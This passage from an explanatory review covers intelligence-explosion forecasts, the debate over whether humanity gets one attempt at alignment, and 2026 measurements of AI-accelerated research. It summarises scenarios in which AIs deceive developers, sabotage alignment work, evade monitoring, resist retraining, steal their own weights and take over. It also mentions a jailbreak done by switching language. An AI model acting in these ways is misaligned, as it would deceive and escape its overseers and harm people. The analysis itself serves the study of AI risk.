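Tadepalli then estimated both from recent data. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. For capability he used the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumed that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, which means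 that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a figure of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Efficiency was the more limiting factor in 80% of them, and both figures exceeded 1 in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. One published estimate of that rate, based on the prices of open models, is 3.2-fold a year, while another, which counts only improvements that don't depend on the size of the training run, is about 9% a year. If the second estimate were right for a world with fixed compute, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1 and the loop would quickly die out.

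Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so his conditions would have to hold even if that compute doesn't limit the loop. His capability figure may also be too generous. Toby Ord observes that an AI's time horizon could rise to infinity while it still lacked abilities that the test tasks don't measure, such as creativity or learning on the job.

All these calculations hold hardware fixed, but AI could also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider loop that includes research in other industries and the reinvestment of higher output. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as AI took over new tasks fast enough. This wider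 loop partly answers the compute objection, but it involves factories and the rest of the economy, where more people would notice it.

### How short a generation can get

In such models, a singularity is a date at which the equations reach infinity. Hardly anyone expects that to happen literally, but Ord found that a singularity is harder to reach, even mathematically, than the usual equations suggest. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, so AI benefits from each tiny gain at once. In practice, researchers must first find the improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time.

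Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply AI's ability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Starting from 1, ability reaches 2 after six months, 8 after a year, 64 after eighteen months and 1,024 after two years. This is faster than exponential growth, since doubling every generation would bring ability only to 16 in two years. But by any date, only a finite number of generations have passed, and each has added a finite amount. The curve therefore keeps getting steeper without becoming vertical, however large the gains.

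A vertical curve requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, as it does for Yudkowsky's chip designers who think at the speed of their own chips. Ord shows that adding the same small amount each generation is enough to produce one, provided that the generation time falls fast enough.

He thinks a minimum generation time is likely. A program that improves the tools around an AI model might complete its loop in seconds, but without a better model it would soon run out of improvements. Finding a better training method takes months, and designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. If generations stop getting shorter and each one improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes a fast exponential and later levels off as AI approaches some other limit. Eth and Davidson's calculation that any number of training runs could fit into eight months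 would no longer hold once the runs could get no shorter.

Ord's result does little to weaken the growth claim, which doesn't require infinite growth. With a minimum generation time of one month, an AI that doubles its efficiency every generation would improve 4,096-fold in a year. The result is a bigger problem for attempts to measure the loop. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times behave later.

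### Data and feedback from the world

AI researchers in a data centre also need to know whether their changes have made a model better at anything that matters. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the loop would run short of this information. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Coding is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the text only describes the work, so training on it is like teaching a program chess from commentary instead of from games. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Learning more from each example doesn't solve this if there are no relevant examples.

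Simulated practice is hard to substitute for real work because AI researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether they have simulated it properly. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known coding test, and coding is easier to simulate than most work. Simulations also can't supply information that doesn't exist yet, such as what customers will choose. He concludes that AI will have to spend years working in the economy before it becomes superhuman at most things, however fast AI research goes.

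Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory, so a learning method designed inside a data centre would very likely work on real jobs too. The AI researchers would also have some real tasks to check it on. The reply adds that software progress means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, so the loop does not depend on ever more data.

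Reed had considered an AI that learns on the job and objected that nobody can pick the best learning method without a varied set of problems to try it on. Human evolution supports both sides. Humans can learn string theory although savanna life contained nothing like it, which favours Forethought. But evolution tested learners in the real world for a very long time, and that testing is the resource-intensive part of Reed's account.

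Even if Reed is right, his objection affects AI research less than any other field. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that optimists expect software research to be the easiest stage to automate because computers can check code and the experts work at the same companies. The loop could then greatly improve AI's abilities in programming and machine learning while other abilities improved slowly, an uneven result that Chalmers allowed for in 2010. A misaligned system from such a loop might be superhuman at breaking into computers but ordinary at politics, so the takeover claim would change but still apply.

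### Judgement and the strength of the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the scarce input is judgement. In the newsletter's 2025 piece *State of play of AI progress*, he described AI research as far messier than the problems companies train their models on. His example was the Tülu 3 project, where a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. The team had not been aiming for that, and he called it a lucky find.

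By March 2026 AI agents had made much of the engineering in Lambert's field easier, and in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* he accepted that they would also take over basic model research. He still expected friction to weaken the loop considerably. Agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas, so ten thousand of them contribute much less than ten thousand different researchers. He compared this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that cannot be split among workers limits how much faster the job can get. If that part is a tenth of the job, no number of workers can make the job more than ten times faster. Lambert also noted that a researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every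 day, and that people will keep deciding which projects get compute.

A commenter on the 2025 article had already answered some of this, pointing out that forecasts of an explosion concern AI that beats people at the whole job of research, including the messy work with data. Companies could train AI to do that by rewarding it for ideas that improved a model or for accurately predicting experiment results. As for compute, a company would get back more than it spent on AI researchers if they quickly made its models cheaper to run.

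The reply works well against the limit on how many agents a person can direct, because AI systems could direct other agents. It is weaker against the problem of similar ideas, which would remain without any people involved. The growth equation can represent this problem through λ, the penalty for researchers duplicating each other's work, but estimates of λ come from human researchers, who differ from one another much more than copies of a model do.

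Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author who is usually optimistic about technology, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the whole loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, this is a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Each improvement in AI would lead to further improvements a tenth to a fifth as large, and the whole chain would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

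Naam's figure relies on a model that Whitfill and eight other economists published in the summer of 2026. Two of them had already described its limits in a note for METR (2026). They called their estimates of the model's inputs "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain input was how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the central link in the loop. They considered possible limits, including data, experiments and the compute for training and running models, but found overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam's figure also describes the loop as it is now, and the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. The two economists thought AI companies could publish much more of the data needed to measure the loop's strength.

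## Autumn 2025: whether gradual progress allows more than one attempt at alignment

The disputes over returns and compute are about how fast the loop could run. In September 2025 another dispute began over what people could learn while it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares had just published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and will fail. Critics replied that AI is improving gradually, so people will have many chances to learn from their mistakes. Both sides cited *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a scenario published that April in which AI agents take over an AI company's research step by step.

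### The scenario both sides cite

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. The scenario measures this help with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. The multiplier takes into account the time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress in the scenario.

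| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | State of its alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Misaligned, but not working against the company |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | The same |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Misaligned, and willing to scheme against the company |

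The story takes the shortage of compute seriously. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which is the labour of 15 million people, each better at AI research than any real person. They speed up algorithmic progress only fiftyfold because they have to wait for experiments. Even so, OpenBrain goes from an AI that matches the best human coder to superintelligence in nine months. (2027 was the most likely year for this when the scenario came out, but the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later.)

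Misalignment enters through training, without any system having to rewrite its own goals. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. Outside areas such as coding, where the company can check the answers, the training process can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-3 therefore learns to do what looks good to its developers. Early in training it sometimes makes up data, and it does this less as training continues. The developers would see the same decline whether it was becoming more honest or better at lying.

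Two other things make the problem harder to catch. From March 2027 the models do much of their reasoning in long lists of numbers that people can't read. According to the scenario, if the models were still reasoning in plain English at that point, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. Agent-3 also does much of the work of aligning Agent-4. It more or less tries, but it fails for the same reasons as the human staff. It can't tell success from failure well enough, and nobody in charge wants to give up performance for safety.

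The staff then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and somebody leaks them to the press. A committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down, with a Chinese competitor only a few months behind. If they vote to continue, the misaligned AIs align their successors to their own goals, end up running most of the world, and kill almost everyone in 2030. If they vote to slow down, they shut Agent-4 down and switch to a safer way of building AI, which works. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in episode 50 of a podcast on AI risk (Filan 2026) that they had also tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find realistic politics for it.

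### The book and its fictional AI

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's argument, which starts from the fact that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, so they can't tell from a model's weights how it will behave. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as though it wants things, much as a chess program protects its queen. It may end up with goals that have little to do with what its trainers intended, a point Soares made in 2022 with a comparison to human evolution. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and people would lose a conflict with it.

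Yudkowsky and Soares then argue in the book that nobody will be able to learn from the failure, because humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." They compare the problem to space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where a reaction can accelerate faster than the operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the designers missed. In the online supplement they add that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under a "different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so relying on the tests would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

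Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a model built by a company called Galvanic. When Sable finishes training, it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when the book came out. Galvanic has Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new method that lets it do far more thinking in parallel. During the night its reasoning changes so much that the company's monitoring stops working. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm that goes off at thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts but stays silent when the thoughts turn to electricity. They also give a real example, in which companies trained chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and users could still get around the training in 2024 by asking in Portuguese.

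Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs it where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence only after people have lost control. This reverses the order in most of the older stories, where the intelligence explosion comes first and makes the takeover possible.

### Collier's objection

Clara Collier reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine in September 2025, in *More Was Possible*. She argued that having only one shot matters so much because the book assumes, with hardly a mention, that the dangerous system will be so different from existing AI that studying existing AI teaches people nothing useful about it. Someone who expects continuous progress, even fairly fast continuous progress, should expect more than one shot. She therefore thought the claim that everyone will certainly die needs a sudden jump in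 ability, and found only two sentences on this in the introduction. Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

Some evidence supported Collier. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range. She also pointed out that he had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's mind by hand. Because his conclusion had stayed the same while almost everything about the technology changed, she doubted that the book's facts about current models contributed much to its argument.

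That second complaint is weaker than the first. A conclusion can survive a change in technology if it never depended on the technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe theirs didn't. But then a reader shouldn't treat the chapters on how present-day models work as the main evidence for their conclusion.

### Harms's reply

Max Harms (2025), who works on alignment at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He believes an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but denies that the book relies on one. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much before it takes over, to show that the danger would remain without an intelligence explosion. Soares had already taken this position in 2022.

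Harms also objected that "continuous" doesn't mean "slow". *AI 2027* extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills almost everyone. Collier had cited the same scenario as a moderate one, in which several competing AIs become more capable over years and people have plenty of chances to catch them. Harms thought this was a misreading, because the competition in the story mostly makes people rush.

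Harms is right about the pace, since nine months is not long and OpenBrain's rivals do nothing to restrain Agent-4. Collier is right that the people in the story get a real choice, and in one ending they choose well. (They face a harder choice in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind it.)

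In his main reply, Harms said current alignment work was insufficient but not irrelevant, and that Yudkowsky didn't consider it irrelevant either. He imagined astronomers detecting an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies. The number of attempts depends on whether failure is global, deadly and irreversible, not on how much people know beforehand. A weaker AI that tried to take over and failed would teach people something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

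### How sudden is Sable?

In comments under Harms's post, Clara Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the book needs a classic intelligence explosion. She still thought its story needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and the ones before it, because Sable gains the ability and the desire to escape overnight. She said she had meant only that gradual progress might make everything fine, not that it would. She would have agreed with a book saying that the risk is unacceptably high, but she thought this book's claim that everyone will die required a much better argument.

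Another commenter disputed her account of Sable. Earlier models in the book had already been caught reasoning about how to avoid retraining, and engineers, not Sable, had introduced the unreadable style of reasoning. The leap comes from three technical advances arriving in one training run, and the commenter thought it was similar to the difference between recent generations of OpenAI's models. A third participant conceded that Sable develops a new way of thinking during the night that breaks the monitoring and raises its abilities at the same time, and that a more continuous story might not include this. But monitoring could also fail without any jump in ability. For example, if a model learns sarcasm, an overseer with no sense of humour will misread what it writes from then on.

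Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, found one detail of the book's story implausible. He thought a company with a new way to run an AI in parallel would probably try it on a small scale first and then expand in steps, if only because engineering usually works that way. He added that a company as careless as he expects real ones to be might still run into serious trouble. So the story could keep most of its danger without the sudden events of a single night, but it would then need a reason why nobody learned from the smaller runs.

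### Two different claims about "one attempt"

Collier and Harms were partly arguing about two separate questions. One is whether weaker systems provide useful evidence about the first system that could take over. The other is whether people could recover if they got that system wrong. Other technologies show that the answers can come apart:

| | People can recover from failure | People cannot recover from failure |
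|---|---|---|
| **Earlier tests are informative** | Airliners: wind tunnels help, and engineers learn from crashes | Space probes: tests on Earth help, but nobody can fetch the probe back |
| **Earlier tests are misleading** | Drugs that work in mice and not in people: doctors can stop the trial | Deflecting an asteroid whose composition nobody knows, with an untried method |

Gradual progress is a reason to put AI in the top row, but not to move it from the right-hand column to the left. Harms is therefore right that Collier's original inference from continuous progress to more than one shot doesn't hold. But the top right-hand box contains space probes, and engineers have landed several of them successfully at the first attempt. A single attempt can succeed, depending on how much the practice helps.

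Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would have a 90% chance of failing if they had to align a superintelligence today, and that they study ten generations of weaker systems first. If each generation removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the chance of failure falls to about 10%. If each removes only a fiftieth, it is still 74%. Progress is equally gradual in both cases, and people get only one attempt at aligning the superintelligence. Nobody has measured how much people learn from one generation about the next, and the dispute depends on something like that number.

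Harms had a reason to expect it to be low. An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by plotting, so it may not plot, and the first system able to succeed might also be the first that tries. He thought this was uncertain and that the book didn't depend on it. On this argument, ability can rise smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly. An AI that values obedience at 1, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at 0 should rebel once its chance of success passes 10%. If successive versions have chances of 6%, 9% and 12%, the developers see two obedient systems and then a rebellion.

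This example also helps Collier, because an AI that rebels with a 12% chance of success will usually fail, and people will survive with an alarming warning. The worst outcome requires a patient AI, like those in *AI 2027*, which Lifland told Filan wait until they are almost sure they can survive without people. An AI that expects its company to replace it within months with a model that has other goals has less reason to wait. Automated research reduces this pressure to act early if the AI can pass its own goals on to its successor, as happens in the scenario's bad ending.

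There may also be more than one critical attempt because several companies are building these systems, and each will go on to build stronger ones. This adds to the risk. If ten systems capable of takeover appear in turn, and each has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned and taking over, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Aligning an early system reduces the danger only if people can use it to protect themselves from later ones, or can stop others from building them.

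The main positions in the debate therefore need different premises:

| Claim | What it needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will die (the book) | No recovery from failure, and too little learned beforehand whatever people do | A fast intelligence explosion |
| The danger is extreme (Harms) | No recovery from failure, and a serious chance that people will have learned too little | A sudden break, or certainty |
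| People might be fine (Collier) | Lessons from weaker systems that carry over well enough | Recovery from a successful takeover |
| People get several attempts (Collier's first wording) | Dangerous failures that people survive | A slow takeoff |

Collier's revised claim is much easier to defend than her first one. She later questioned the premise about recovery too, because she doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world regardless of how the rest of the world responded.

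### How anyone can be confident

Someone who holds the book's position has to know that the lessons learned before the critical system will not be enough. Shlegeris argued that this assumes a lot. The book often limits its claim to superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques, and he had a lot of sympathy with that version, but at other times it drops the condition. Getting from the limited claim to the one in the title also requires believing that whatever changes between now and superintelligence won't affect the outcome. By then, people may have been using powerful AI for years, and researchers may have much more experience with AIs causing unintended harm.

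Kraus found the same gap in the Sable story. In it, there is no meaningful AI regulation, hundreds of companies adopt the model uncritically, and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus also asked why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first one that could not be stopped. Without such a break, using each generation to improve the safety of the next could keep working.

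Harms conceded part of this in the comments. He agreed that the book doesn't show that death is certain, and he rejected the defence that it is only about current techniques, because what matters is how good alignment will be when someone builds a superintelligence. He still thought the book was a good argument for treating the danger as extreme. Collier answered that the difference matters in practice, because if disaster is inevitable, the only sensible policy is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but if it is only possible, people have to weigh risks and compare measures.

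The philosopher William MacAskill, of Forethought, had the same disagreement with Rob Bensinger of MIRI in late September. MacAskill's best guess was that fully automating AI research would compress three to five years of progress, at the current rate, into one. He gave perhaps a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger software explosion. The smaller explosion would leave some time for learning. At four times the current pace, a model that would have been the world's best for a year would hold that place for three months, which is still enough time for a good deal of testing. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and wanted to pursue many partial measures together, including ways to slow the explosion.

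Bensinger, like Harms, said that critics had mistaken "insufficient" for "irrelevant". MacAskill replied by asking how anyone could be so confident that all the available measures together would be insufficient, and that only a worldwide halt would make a difference. He pointed out that people will have help from AIs close to human level, and may gain extra time by restraining misaligned systems or making deals with them. Bensinger had also argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything would go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that a 10% chance of ruin was not the book's claim.

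He was right about the book, but Bensinger's figure is enough to support much of what MIRI wants. A 10% chance of everyone dying would justify slowing down, monitoring compute and demanding far better evidence from AI companies. MacAskill supported having the option to slow down, and Bensinger later accepted that MacAskill was less complacent than he had thought. But a 10% risk can't establish that partial measures are useless. That claim requires the book's near-certainty, and neither Bensinger nor the book gave an argument strong enough to justify that certainty.

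Another weak point in MacAskill's case is how much it relies on help from AI. Shlegeris's review takes a similar line, and one of its readers described the plan as going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. But Kraus thought it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to contribute useful ideas and still safe enough to use. The agents that would supply this help also shorten the time available, so the outcome depends on whether they speed up alignment as much as everything else.

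## 2026: measurements of automated research inside AI companies

The time people will have between one AI system and the next depends on how much AI already speeds up the research. Until 2026, outsiders had to infer the speedup mostly from the models companies released. Anthropic and OpenAI then published figures on their own research, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The results mainly concern the first step of the growth claim, that better AI speeds up AI research.

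### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the average person who writes code at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in the years before 2025. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

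Tom's Hardware reports two other company figures. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Engineers have presumably already optimised the code behind real training runs, so a similar speedup there is unlikely.

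Anthropic also tracked the share of research work that Claude did with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to the growth claim because it tracks delegated research rather than typing. But people delegate the easiest work to hand over, so the first quarter of the work may contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. If every piece of research needed the different kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI took over 26% of the work entirely but didn't help with the rest, people could do at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much research as before.

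In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) read from one of OpenAI's charts that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of usage were using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks before. That is $2.7 million a year per person at list prices, though OpenAI's real cost is probably much lower. This spending shows how much the researchers rely on agents, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from them.

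### From lines of code to the pace of research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much eight times as much code would increase a researcher's output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the time. If only the amount of code changes, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

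Kwa then considered reasons why this could be too high. AI may write longer code to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. People also ask agents for code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a web page for tracking long experiments, and that code may be worth very little.

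Finally, research needs compute as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, suggested that the pace of research might rise with the power 0.55 of labour and 0.45 of compute. Applying each step in turn, with compute unchanged, gives:

| Increase in | Taking the code count as it stands | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
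| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

An eightfold rise in code is consistent with research going 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate was a roughly 2.5-fold increase in output per researcher, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

His calculation also bears on the argument about bottlenecks. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, researchers freed from all their coding could do twice as much other work and would need only twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so either the two kinds of work substitute for each other to some degree, or a lot of the new code is of little use. The calculation doesn't show whether labour can replace compute, which is a harder limit.

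Staff surveys give higher estimates. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported four times as much output with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* pointed out that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Its author thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) judged that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people answered and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Developers can also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

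Anthropic's official estimates were much lower than those from its survey. In April, it said AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was "well short of" a doubling. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), it still put the effect below a doubling, but with less confidence because models had begun to score so highly on its most concrete tests that further improvement no longer showed.

### METR's assessment

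METR then made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training methods, computing, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR's access to Anthropic's systems was restricted, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

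The published estimate uses a benchmark index. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers models that it has not released. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main results:

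| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
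| Share of the current acceleration caused by AI | Perhaps 80% |

Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The index is an abstract scale, but a steady rise on it corresponds roughly to the time horizon doubling at a steady rate. If that relationship holds, a time horizon that used to double about every four months would now double about every two.

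METR gave two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, and the gap would not be a reason to doubt 1.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reported. METR was much less sure of the 80% figure, which it called a guess, and it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

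Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes the company roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This agrees fairly well with the range from Kwa's method, although neither calculation is precise. People could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached a doubling because progress was almost twice as fast as before, but probably not twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

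Anthropic's own estimate was near the same border. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described a private version of the August risk report in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, though Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

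The assessment surprised many people who follow the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thought the result put reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That seems too strong, because the scenario's multiplier leaves out growth in compute. If algorithms supplied half of the old rate of progress, as Forethought's simulation assumed, and compute still adds as much as before, then algorithmic progress has risen from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old total rate, a 2.8-fold increase. Without AI it would have reached about 0.7, so AI has roughly doubled it. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a doubling puts Anthropic close to its schedule.

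### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered the best alternative account of METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024. The ECI scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before they answer. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor about a year later. On this account, each company's rate of improvement doubled once, when it learned to use reinforcement learning at large scale, and people are crediting coding agents with a gain that Anthropic got from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

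This would also help explain the 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, a trend that includes its models would bend less after that date. METR had seen far more of Anthropic's data than an outside reader and still thought that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. But METR also believed that other factors mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with part of nostalgebraist's account. The two could both be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and agents kept it going.

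An earlier analysis by Epoch AI suggests something similar. It tested whether AI progress had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, and one of its four measures showed no change. On that measure, a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise faster because companies have started training for that kind of test.

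The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay had an AI agent redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the points fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, then growth at about 1.6 times the earlier slope. A jump suggests a one-time gain from a larger or better model family, while a lasting change in slope suggests that the research itself has changed. METR had rejected a jump alone, but the data are consistent with a jump plus a steeper slope. dprkay concluded that the present rate may be about double the earlier rate, and that the average for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times.

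Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the published text. The researchers use the company's agents every day, so their disagreement is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 80%.

### Pretraining loss

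On 22 November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He concluded that the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, is a good way to track progress. He also wanted companies to use the loss to decide when to slow down.

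The published measure is log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model's prediction is spread over. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some values that OpenAI measured on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model.

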